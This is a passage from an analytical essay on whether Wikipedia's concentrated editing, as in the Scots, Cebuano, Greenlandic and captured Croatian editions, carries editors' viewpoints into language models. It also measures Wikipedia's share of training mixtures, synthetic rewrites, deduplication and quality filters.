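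It is fairer to compare Wikipedia with another encyclopedia than with a benchmark of fifty percent, which is unrealistic because an encyclopedia that relies on published sources will inherit the past exclusion of women from politics, science and newspapers. Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue made this comparison in *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica* (2011). Wikipedia had more articles about women than Britannica did, but the articles that Britannica had and Wikipedia lacked were disproportionately about women. A lack of sources can't explain that part of the gap, since Britannica's experts had found some.

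Wikipedia's editors are mostly men. Wikimedia Foundation surveys have generally put women at 9 to 15 percent of editors, but they probably undercount women, who seem less likely to respond. When Hill and Shaw corrected a 2008 survey for this in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013), their estimate of women's share rose from 12.7 to 16.1 percent. A mostly male group plausibly writes more about men, though the figures on editors and on biographies don't prove that one causes the other.

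In *Ms. Categorized* (2021), the sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that editors were also more likely to nominate women's biographies than men's for deletion as insufficiently notable, even when the women met Wikipedia's criteria. These nominations also tend to come sooner after an article's creation than they do for men. Even when a nomination fails, the article's author has to spend time defending the article instead of writing another.

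A well-known example is Donna Strickland, a Canadian physicist. In May 2018 a reviewer rejected a draft article about her because it had too few independent sources. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and an article about her appeared the same day.

Organised efforts have helped. Women in Red began in 2015, and women's share of biographies has risen steadily since, though some of that rise might have happened anyway because newspapers now write more about women. A 2017 study by Aaron Halfaker of the Wikimedia Foundation is more convincing about cause because it found a sharp change. Articles about women scientists had been worse than the average Wikipedia article for years, but they began to improve rapidly around 2013 and soon overtook it. Halfaker called this the "Keilana effect" after the editor who had led the work, Emily Temple-Wood. A few very active editors had reduced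 a gap that many casual editors had left alone for a decade.

Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón studied two feminist editing campaigns and concluded that they added articles about women who would otherwise have been missing, but did less to make those articles visible through links from the rest of the encyclopedia. The lack of links matters less for a model than for a reader, because software that copies every article will include those that nothing links to.

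The geographical gap is larger still. In 2014 Mark Graham and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped 3.3 million articles with coordinates, in 44 languages. Slightly more than half fell inside a circle around Europe that contains about 2.5 percent of the world's land. Europe is densely populated and has a lot of recorded history, so some imbalance is reasonable, but not nearly that much. Volunteers can't close the gap just by writing more articles, because many places have the same shortage of published sources that kept Fati Mariko out of Wikipedia.

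The early editors may well have started these gaps by writing about what they knew. But the gaps would probably look similar today if a different group of English-speaking volunteers had arrived first, because the shortage of sources and the makeup of the later editors also contribute to them.

### The dispute over Israel and Palestine

The most heavily documented recent argument about concentrated editing concerns articles on Israel and the Palestinians. In a March 2025 report called *Editing for Hate*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) made the same accusation as the House members' letter, that about 30 prolific editors worked for years to tilt these articles against Israel. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions.

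By then the Arbitration Committee had already acted. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the topic indefinitely, including people on both sides of the conflict, for conduct such as edit warring and persistently non-neutral editing. It also created a "balanced editing restriction", which it can impose on individual editors. In any 30 days, they may make no more than a third of their edits to articles and talk pages on the conflict. The committee evidently thought that a few people devoting themselves to one contested subject could be a problem in itself. It did not rule on whether the articles were slanted against Israel, because it doesn't rule on content.

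ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) argues that bias still shapes the articles despite the bans, and that nobody has reviewed the banned editors' work. According to The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026), the ADL found that 91 percent of one permanently banned editor's changes were still intact. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), covering the same research, reports that 19 active accounts still shape the articles' framing.

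Banning an editor doesn't remove their sentences, but the 91 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how much of an ordinary editor's work on the same articles survives. Many edits only fix links or formatting, and nobody would have a reason to undo those. The figure also comes from a single editor, who may not be typical. In Zhang's study of climate change articles, sentences last edited by people whom Wikipedia later blocked were revised more often than other sentences, which suggests that other editors usually examine such work.

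Supporters of the accused editors describe a campaign in the opposite direction. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accuses the ADL and several other organisations of using surveillance to expose and intimidate editors, and of pressuring the Arbitration Committee from outside. If volunteers leave a topic because they fear being identified, the articles will come to reflect the views of editors who are harder to frighten. This is the same mechanism Steinsson describes, with a different cause.

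Tech for Palestine and the ADL advocate for opposite sides of the conflict, so neither is a neutral judge. The ADL also has a dispute with Wikipedia, whose editors decided in June 2024 to treat it as a generally unreliable source on the conflict. Neither organisation has published a comparison that applies the same measure of slant to articles these editors dominated and to similar articles they left alone, which is the kind of comparison Greenstein and Zhu made.

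Early contributors have little protection in these arguments. In June 2026 Wikipedia indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, who co-founded it 25 years earlier. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger had been promoting a proposal to prevent bias against "currently disfavoured views and groups", including Jewish and pro-Israel views. Editors said the ban was for canvassing, or recruiting supporters outside Wikipedia to sway a decision on the site. Sanger denies canvassing.

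## Checking the claim on small language editions

Small language editions are the best place to look for evidence that a few editors can shape a model's viewpoints. An early slant can fade on a busy English article because many people with different views edit it, but a small edition may have nobody to do that. One person can write a large part of the encyclopedia, and there may be little other text in the language for a model to learn from.

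They also provide something close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to vary much as a researcher would have varied them. Croatia, Serbia, Bosnia and Montenegro share what most linguists treat as one language, Serbo-Croatian, which has four Wikipedias. A small group of administrators took over decisions on one of the four and used them to control what its articles said, but this did not happen on the other three.

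### Scots: one teenager, perhaps 40 percent of the articles

Scots is the Germanic language of Lowland Scotland, related to English and only very distantly to Gaelic. Its Wikipedia opened in 2005. In 2013 a 12-year-old American who did not speak Scots began adding articles and later became an administrator, according to Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager* (2020). The editor apparently took text from the English Wikipedia and swapped in words from an online dictionary, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scots Wikipedia*.

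Estimates of the teenager's share vary. Neatorama gives about 20,000 articles and *Scots Wikipedia* over 23,000, and both call this a third of the edition. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) gives a range from a fifth to a half. The edition had about 58,000 articles at the time, so 23,000 would be nearly 40 percent. All these figures are counts of articles, not words.

The result was mangled English presented as Scots. The Herald reports that the teenager used "an aw" wherever English has "also", so Charles V became "king o the Holy Roman Empire and an aw Spain". Other words, such as "pheesics", seem to have been made up. But an article translated from the English Wikipedia keeps the original's framing and choice of facts, so the teenager probably added very little slant.

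This went on for seven years, until a Reddit user called Ultach pointed it out in August 2020. The administrator then admitted that the edition had no Scottish contributors. The Scots Language Centre offered to bring Scots speakers together to repair the articles. It reports that the editor, by then 19, had recognised the problem.

The case is good evidence that one person's words can fill much of an edition and survive for years, but this editor arrived eight years after the launch, so it is poor evidence about early editors.

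### Cebuano: an encyclopedia written by a bot

Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has well over 15 million speakers. Its Wikipedia has around six million articles, more than the German or French editions. Lsjbot, a bot belonging to the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, wrote most of these articles. It produces short articles by putting data about species and places into standard sentences.

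The skew here is in coverage. The edition has an enormous amount about beetles and hills, and comparatively little about things a Filipino reader might want to look up. This skew persists because Lsjbot's articles still make up most of the edition. The bot arrived years after the edition opened, so its dominance doesn't date from the founders' time.

The Cebuano edition is a useful check on the statistics because its cumulative Gini looks normal even though a machine wrote most of it. Yun and colleagues single it out as a typical example because, once it had passed about 10,000 edits, its Gini followed the average curve for all 863 projects.

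A measure of diversity can mislead too. Aragón and Sáez-Trumper (2021), in *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects*, looked at how widely each large edition's edits and page views were spread across countries. They used entropy,

S = −Σ p_c · log(p_c)

where p_c is the share that comes from country c. S is 0 if everything comes from one country, and it rises as the activity spreads more evenly over more countries. Cebuano had high entropy for edits but low entropy for views. In other words, its readers were concentrated in a few places while its edits seemed to come from all over the world. Aragón and Sáez-Trumper suggest that bots running in different countries may be responsible. (It would have to be several bots, as a single one running in Sweden would lower the figure.) Anyone who took the high entropy as a sign of a healthy international community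 would be badly wrong.

### Greenlandic: nobody in control

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. Only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the decision that closed it. Most articles were very short or unintelligible. People who couldn't read the language had pasted in machine translations, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from AI tools such as Google Translate.

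Only one active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, was left to find and delete the nonsense. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, tried to rescue the site and found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. On 12 September 2025, the Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing Wikimedia editions, accepted a proposal to close the site. Any content worth keeping was to move to the incubator for new editions.

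The Greenlandic Wikipedia had so few editors that no elite had entrenched itself. Errors accumulated because too few people could recognize them.

### Croatian: capture by a second generation

Only the Croatian case involves political opinions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs it from 15 interviews, including five with Croatian editors and four with Serbian ones.

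The Croatian edition opened in February 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. One of them was for a time almost the only active "bureaucrat", the role that can appoint and remove administrators. Another built a personal following and coordinated it through private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, a volunteer with special powers across all editions, this administrator also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers". Checkusers can see accounts' IP addresses and are supposed to catch people who secretly run several accounts, known as sockpuppets. An edition loses its main protection against sockpuppets when its checkusers owe their position to the people they should be checking.

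The Wikimedia Foundation later concluded that the group had controlled the edition from 2011 to 2020. It described the members as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. They reverted the edits of people who disagreed and blocked them, sometimes on technicalities. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had cited a rule against hate speech to block someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias.

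The best-known result concerns Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

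Kharazian and colleagues don't report the group's share of edits or text, so it is unclear how much of the edition the group wrote. It may not have needed to write a large share, since blocking opponents takes much less work than writing an encyclopedia. In 2011, near the start of the group's control, Kubelka and Šoštarić had experts review 250 Croatian Wikipedia articles across 11 subjects. The reviewers rated 91 percent of the articles neutral and 2 percent non-neutral. Neutrality may well have declined afterwards, but most articles in any encyclopedia are about subjects like chemistry and football, where a nationalist has little to distort.

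Sockpuppets would also distort any count of edits per person. The leading administrator, Kubura, used about 80 of them. If one person spreads 8,000 edits evenly across 80 accounts, the statistics show 80 fairly active people with 100 edits each. Edits on a captured wiki could therefore look more evenly distributed than those on an honest one.

Volunteers had complained since about 2007 and Croatian newspapers since 2010, but the capture lasted until editors from across Wikimedia voted to ban Kubura in November 2020. Several other administrators lost their powers in March 2021. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report for a newsletter published by Wikipedia's volunteers, describes people rewriting articles and disaffected editors coming back. The recovery looks a bit fragile. The Foundation's report warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and the number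 of people making at least five edits a month had passed 200 by early 2022 but was back to about 135 in July 2024.

### Why the related editions escaped

Kharazian and colleagues give the following figures for the four editions. The number of articles per active editor is calculated from theirs.

| Edition | Launched | Articles | Active editors (monthly average) | Articles per active editor | Readers' devices (monthly average) |
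|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 11,400 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 2,100 | 4 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 1,200 | 4 million |

The Serbo-Croatian edition had only 40 active editors for 457,000 articles, so it should have been captured first if a shortage of editors were enough to cause capture. The Croatian edition had the fewest articles per editor of the four, even though these averages cover several years in which its administrators were driving people away.

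Kharazian and colleagues explain the difference with three conditions, which put an edition at greatest risk when they coincide.

The Croatian and Serbian editions were worth capturing because they had large audiences to whom national stories mattered. A nationalist had little to gain from the Serbo-Croatian edition, which search engines rarely showed people and which a Serbian editor described as a place for "outcasts" who had fallen out with the national editions. The Bosnian edition had the smallest audience.

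**Newcomers can't get power.** On the Croatian edition, people rose through personal relationships with the group in charge. On the Serbian edition, a founder recalled, anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two became a bureaucrat. This meant that no clique could control appointments. Another Serbian editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about "50-50".

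Rules constrained administrators less in the Croatian edition than in the Serbian one. The Serbian edition had written procedures for removing administrators, and voters in those elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which makes it harder for one person to vote from several accounts. The Croatian page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021. Serbia also had an active Wikimedia chapter, a legal nonprofit that brought in new people and outside attention.

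The explanation is plausible, and it fits what Shi and colleagues found about politically mixed groups of editors. But it comes from the same cases it explains. The first condition accounts for the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which leaves only the Croatian edition, which was captured, and the Serbian edition, which wasn't, to support the other two conditions. Many other differences between those two editions could explain the outcome. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers to Croatian's 4.9 million, so its edition had more potential editors, and perhaps the Croatian edition just happened to attract two unusually determined people. The interviewees also already knew the outcome of the events they described.

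A fairer test would score many other editions on the three conditions before checking which had been captured. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar trouble in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, which are candidates for such a test. The Japanese edition is large, so large editions are not necessarily safe.

### Early concentration did not foretell it

None of this supports the idea that a wiki's first heavy editors fix its viewpoint. The Croatian founders had faded before the group that captured the edition took over. The second generation could still be called "early" because they arrived within a few years of the launch, but that changes the claim from "the founders stayed dominant" to "whoever is dominant after about four years may stay dominant".

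The level of inequality wouldn't have predicted capture either. Wikimedia projects typically reach a high Gini early on, so a high figure can't distinguish the few that will be captured. Heavy reliance on a few accounts doesn't always lead to capture. By 2023, bots had created 49 percent of the Serbian edition's articles and made 53 percent of its edits, yet it was the one that resisted. Nobody seems to have published the human editors' early shares for all four editions, so those shares could still turn out to differ.

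The way each edition distributed power does seem to have lasted from the early years. The Serbian founders let other people share power, and the edition developed rules. The Croatian founders apparently did neither, which left an opening for people whose politics they may not have shared. This is path dependence, but it counts against the claim, because you could have predicted little about the articles of 2015 from the Croatian founders' own views.

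The Serbian edition escaped capture, but it still wasn't neutral. Kharazian and colleagues cite Richard Rogers's comparison of articles on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces massacred Bosniaks in 1995. An early Serbian version played down the killings before an edit war broke out, while the Croatian and Bosnian articles called them genocide. An edition can lean toward its readers' national history even if no one has seized control of it.

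### Three articles, two shared sources

In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, now part of Romania. Only two of the sources appeared in more than one edition.

They then used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to classify each citation, based on the surrounding text, as supporting a Romanian account (a heroic defence), a Hungarian one (a treacherous trap) or neither. Two human annotators checked a large sample and mostly agreed with the model's classifications.

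| Article | Supports the Romanian account | Supports the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 45 citations in the Romanian article, 52 in the Hungarian and 22 in the English, so the English row is based on seven citations. Still, the Romanian article is very lopsided, and the Hungarian one shows that national editions can be more balanced.

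An editor can follow every rule and still produce an article like the Romanian one, because Romanian editors read Romanian historians and the neutrality policy requires them to reflect their sources. Creanga and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated the editing was, but their explanation would work even if a thousand people had contributed equally to the article.

They also had a language model score the 2005 to 2024 versions of articles on two other events, on a scale where 100 is most favourable to Romania. The Romanian article on Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article moved between 30 and 65 for years and then jumped to 72 in 2024. Creanga and colleagues guess that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine. These scores are less reliable than the citation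 results, because the human annotators didn't check them. If they are roughly right, early editors did not permanently set the framing in these editions.

Omissions lasted longer. For nearly two decades, the Russian article contained almost nothing about Soviet deportations from Bessarabia, and in 2024 it mentioned them only briefly.

### From a small edition to a model

How much these articles affect a model depends on how much other text in the language it was trained on. Suppose Wikipedia provides a fraction w of a model's training text in some language, and one group wrote a fraction a of that Wikipedia. The group then wrote w × a of the model's training text in that language. If Wikipedia were half of the Scots training text and the teenager wrote 40 percent of that Wikipedia, the teenager's share would be 20 percent. If Wikipedia were 2 percent of the Croatian training text and the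 administrators wrote a tenth of that Wikipedia, their share would be 0.2 percent. The half, the 2 percent and the tenth are invented figures.

For some languages, w is large. Eurac Research notes that Wikipedia can be one of the main sources of online text in a language like Greenlandic, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that it is sometimes the largest. In 2018 Google trained multilingual BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, only on Wikipedia, in about 100 languages that included Cebuano. Google also sampled the smaller editions more often than their size warranted, so that English wouldn't dominate. For English, by contrast, Wikipedia is usually a small part of a modern corpus.

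This text is often terrible. MIT Technology Review estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer articles in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers working on four African languages told it that between 40 and 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Translation programs could learn from these bad articles, and people could then use the programs to write more of them. The closure decision documents machine translations getting into the Greenlandic edition, but it's an inference that those articles make translation programs worse. The inference is reasonable, since a model trained on "an aw" in the wrong place will tend to put it there. But a developer might filter out the bad text, or have so little Greenlandic that the model would be poor anyway.

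The effect on viewpoints is also an inference, and a weaker one. Scots and Greenlandic have little text outside Wikipedia, but the faults in their articles were more in language than in opinion. The Croatian articles had a strong political slant, but Croatian also has newspapers, books and government websites, which dilute it. On a narrow subject like Jasenovac, Wikipedia's share of the Croatian text may be much higher than its overall share. However, the training data of a multilingual model also includes Serbian and English text about Jasenovac, some of which may influence its answers in Croatian. None of the four editions combines a one-sided viewpoint with a scarcity of other text, the combination that would best support the claim.

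Creanga and colleagues measured one effect on a model's output, but it came from the prompt rather than from training. They gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When simply asked to summarise the claims, the model tended to pick a side, and its summary scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim, it scored 1.00. Another instance of a language model assigned the scores, and the test covered only one event. The result is relevant to assistants that look up articles while answering, where one sentence in the instructions may matter more than who wrote the articles.

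The Croatian edition could be used to properly test whether training on Wikipedia shapes a model's viewpoint. A researcher could train two otherwise identical models, one with a 2019 snapshot and the other with a snapshot from after the clean-up, and ask both about Jasenovac in Croatian. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

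## Measuring how much Wikipedia text a model is trained on

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the text that most large models train on today. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that it made up 0.04 percent of the main training mixture for the model of that name, which the Allen Institute for AI released with all its data. A few early editors wrote only a fraction of that text, so they seem unlikely to shape a model's general outlook through it. But Wikipedia's text also reaches models through rewrites, question sets and copies on other websites, and on an obscure subject it may be much of what a model has to learn from.

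### Calculating exposure

A model's exposure to Wikipedia is the same thing as Wikipedia's mixture share:

exposure = (tokens in the source × passes over it) / total training tokens

A pass is one complete run through the source, so three passes over Wikipedia means that every article appears in training three times.

Wikipedia's share of a training mixture depends as much on the mixture's total size as on the amount of Wikipedia text in it. One copy of the English Wikipedia is roughly 4 billion tokens, which is 4 percent of a 100-billion-token mixture but less than 0.07 percent of a 6-trillion-token one. If a small experimental model were trained on 60 billion tokens, including one copy of Wikipedia, that share would be nearly 7 percent, over a hundred times Olmo 3's, even with no article repeated.

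Token counts are only a rough measure of how much Wikipedia text a model is trained on. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.3 billion tokens in the English Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks. The Olmo 3 team reused this collection and counted 3.69 billion, probably because its software splits words differently. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 billion tokens for a different extraction of the English Wikipedia.

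The number of passes can also differ from the plan. Droste and colleagues planned five passes over the English Wikipedia in the first phase of training their model, Soofi S, but they used only 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens they had prepared, or about 4.3 passes. A second phase added about 2.1 passes. Over both phases, the model trained on about 64 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, 0.24 percent of the 26.7 trillion tokens in the whole run.

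### From three-quarters to 0.04 percent

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that early language models relied heavily on Wikipedia. Google trained the original English BERT in 2018 on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 0.8 billion words of books, so Wikipedia made up about three-quarters of its training text.

Developers then moved to web pages, which are far more plentiful, but still gave Wikipedia extra weight. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about three passes over Wikipedia, which made up 3 percent of the training mixture, but used less than half of its filtered web crawl. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI published the same year, includes Wikipedia three times, which amounts to 1.5 percent of the corpus. Meta trained LLaMA (2023) on about two and a half passes over Wikipedia, which made up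 4.5 percent of the mixture, though that share covers 20 languages.

Olmo 3 departed from this practice. Its main training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 2.51 billion came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The team had 3.69 billion tokens available from these sources, so it made only about two-thirds of one pass through them. The mixture contains 4.24 million of the collection's 6.67 million documents, so this stage left out more than a third of them.

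The Olmo 3 team did not repeat Wikipedia in its training mixture, though it made about three passes over its computer code and more than four over web pages about mathematics. This contradicts a frequent claim in writing about training data, that every known mixture upweights Wikipedia, at least if upweighting means repeating. If it means giving a source a bigger share of the mixture than it had of the available text, Wikipedia's share rose only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.042 percent.

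Ettinger and colleagues explain that a source has to be large to affect a model's abilities at this scale, and that small but valuable sources are better saved for midtraining. Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows the main one and uses more carefully selected text. They set the proportions by training many very small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, and they did not use viewpoint as a criterion.

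OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, followed the same logic but kept more of Wikipedia. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three alternative midtraining mixtures, in which Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 7.11 percent of 50 billion tokens, 3.57 percent of 100 billion and 4.86 percent of 300 billion. The largest mixture included the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text four times, and the other two included it once. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture contains no ordinary Wikipedia articles, only exercises that a language model wrote from them.

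### Other open corpora disagree

Developers who have published their training mixtures since 2025 treat Wikipedia very differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, which rules out most of the web. The mixture used to train its Comma model repeats text from Wikimedia projects six times, which brings that text to 8.6 percent of the total. A longer training run went through the whole mixture twice, so the model was trained on the Wikimedia text twelve times.

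*OPEN-1B* (2026) is at the other end, with no separate set of Wikipedia articles in its pretraining mixture. The mixture combines four public collections of web pages, code and mathematical writing, so any Wikipedia text in it would have to come from those collections.

Large models from the chipmaker NVIDIA fall in between. Droste and colleagues list Wikipedia's share of the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, whose design they copied, as 0.6 percent in the first phase and 1.3 percent in the second. The first phase used 23.5 trillion tokens, so 0.6 percent is about 141 billion, or 14 times the largest count above for the English Wikipedia. NVIDIA must have repeated the English text many times, or included rewritten articles or other languages in the category. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Wikipedia is still one of 19 categories of data in NVIDIA's bigger model.

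| Model | Wikipedia's share | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | About 3 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | About 2.5 |
| Comma, shorter run (2025) | 8.6% (all Wikimedia text) | 6 |
| Olmo 3, main stage (2025) | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, first phase (2025) | 0.6% | Unclear |
| Soofi S, both phases (2026) | 0.24% (English only) | About 6.4 |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | No separate set | 0 |

The sixth link in the claim, that a large amount of Wikipedia's text reaches the training collection, therefore holds much better for Comma than for Olmo 3.

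The amount of Wikipedia text used to train the models most people use is unknown, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the data mixtures behind their leading models. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that the makers of proprietary models disclosed little or nothing about their data, often not even its size. The training data of open models may be a poor guide to what those companies use.

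Outsiders can't easily find out how much Wikipedia text a model was trained on by examining the finished model either. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods of telling whether a passage had been in OLMo 2's training data. The best ones averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which companies don't always reveal. The test could not cover Wikipedia because there were no comparable articles that OLMo 2 had not trained on.

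### Exercises and rewrites made from Wikipedia

Counting only Wikipedia articles misses the text that other language models have generated from them. For Olmo 3's midtraining, the developers had the language model Qwen2.5 write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. This produced 4.22 billion tokens. The developers used 3.0 billion of them, which made up 3 percent of the 100-billion-token midtraining mixture.

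Olmo 3 trained on more tokens of exercises about Wikipedia than of Wikipedia itself. Together, the two make up 5.5 billion of about 6.03 trillion tokens, or 0.09 percent.

The exercises are meant to teach reading comprehension, but they could also pass on a framing. For example, the question "When did the revolution begin?" presupposes that the events in Egypt in 2011 were a revolution. Many exercises, though, presumably ask only for a date or a birthplace, which would pass on no framing.

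The exposure formula also doesn't account for when the model trains on a text. Ettinger and colleagues took special care to remove test questions from the midtraining data because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If that is right, 3 billion tokens in midtraining may have more effect than the same number at the start.

NVIDIA instead used a Qwen3 model to revise English Wikipedia articles, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains. The instructions NVIDIA describes cover clarity, formatting and stray code, but not balance. The revision might well remove an early editor's exact words, so WikiWho could no longer trace them, but the choice of facts and the order of the argument would probably survive.

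Other developers then reuse the rewrites. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's public collection supplied about 70 percent of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens. Soofi S was trained on five passes over the part of the collection that contains the Wikipedia rewrites, which came to 5.9 percent of the text prepared for its first phase. Wikipedia may account for less than half of that 5.9 percent, because the same part also contains synthetic mathematics, science and programming problems. If the rewriting model introduced a slant, it would reach all of these models, and no human editor would be responsible for it.

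Training data can also include text that reads like Wikipedia but comes from elsewhere. Niklaus and colleagues tested several ways of rephrasing ordinary web pages for training, including a prompt that turns them into the formal English typical of Wikipedia. A blog post rephrased this way would still express the blogger's opinions. Models trained on a mixture that included the Wikipedia-style text averaged 13.14 on a set of tests, below the 13.77 for models trained on a good selection of unmodified web pages.

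### Copies that survive deduplication

Many websites republish Wikipedia's articles. Web crawls pick up these copies, along with news stories, school essays and blog posts that borrow from Wikipedia without copying it exactly.

Developers try to remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web pages, after some basic filtering, and removed repetition in three steps:

1. They deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion pages.
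2. They grouped pages that were nearly identical, such as the same article with a different header, and kept the one crawled most recently. This left 9.8 billion.
3. They looked for passages of at least 500 bytes, or around 80 words, that occurred more than once, and deleted the extra occurrences. This removed another 14 percent of the text.

This must have removed an enormous number of copied Wikipedia articles, but it can't have removed all of Wikipedia's influence on the web pages. The team ran the third step separately on 57 parts of the collection, so one copy of a passage could remain in each part. Paraphrases and quotations shorter than 500 bytes also stayed in. The team says it applied these steps only to web pages and added the Wikipedia collection separately, so a web page that copied an article would not have been deleted for matching the original.

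Old copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites could expose a model to early editors' words years after those words were removed from Wikipedia. If a website copied an article in 2006 and never updated it, while Wikipedia's editors completely rewrote the original, the two texts would no longer be near-duplicates, and both could end up in the corpus. A study of the text that survives on Wikipedia would not count the early editors' words in the old copy. Nobody seems to have measured how often outdated copies enter a corpus this way.

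Copies and close paraphrases of Wikipedia on other websites could easily add more training text than the articles themselves. Olmo 3's mixture contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages. If 0.1 percent of those tokens (an invented figure) were copied or closely paraphrased from Wikipedia, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, compared with 2.51 billion from the articles. The Olmo 3 team also repeated the highest-rated web pages up to seven times, so a highly rated copy of an article might appear seven times in a mixture that contains the original once or not at all.

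### Filters that took Wikipedia as the model of good text

Wikipedia can affect which other pages a model trains on, because developers have used it to build filters that select high-quality web pages. OpenAI included Wikipedia among the examples of high-quality text for GPT-3's web filter. For LLaMA, Meta trained a filter to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, and discarded the rest.

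A tool called CCNet does it with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. It scores each web page by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens))

where N is the number of tokens in the page. A low score means that the page's wording is predictable to a model that has only read Wikipedia. In the crawl behind Dolma, CCNet put 21.9 percent of the pages in the high-quality group, 28.5 percent in the middle and 49.6 percent in the low group. A developer who kept only the top group would throw away more than three-quarters of the web for not sounding enough like an encyclopedia.

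Soldaini and colleagues filtered by simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, rather than by these scores. They cite Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that any choice of what counts as quality is ideological. Gururangan's team applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter to American high school newspapers, and the filter gave higher ratings to newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

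Meta's approach would have given Wikipedia's editors influence over text they never wrote. If editors prefer to cite certain newspapers, a filter trained on their citations will tend to keep pages similar to those newspapers' pages. But this influence belongs to everyone whose citations were still in the articles when Meta collected them, and there's no obvious reason why the heavy editors of 2002 would have had a large share of it. Early articles often had few or no citations, because Wikipedia became strict about sources only later.

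Newer filters mostly no longer rely on Wikipedia. Olmo 3's filter was trained on collections of questions and answers, including explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and conversations with chatbots, so it favors pages that resemble a helpful answer. That preference could have a slant too, but Wikipedia would not be the direct source.

### A snapshot from 2023, without its footnotes

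Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model came out. Soldaini and colleagues prepared the text for Dolma, and the Olmo 3 team reused it. Later corrections can't reach Olmo 3 through this text, including any changes to the articles on Israel and the Palestinians after the bans of January 2025. The text also lacks biographies of women written after March 2023.

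Some later changes may have entered the training data through the web crawl, which runs to the end of 2024. Keeping only the most recent of several near-identical pages would favour newer versions in the crawl.

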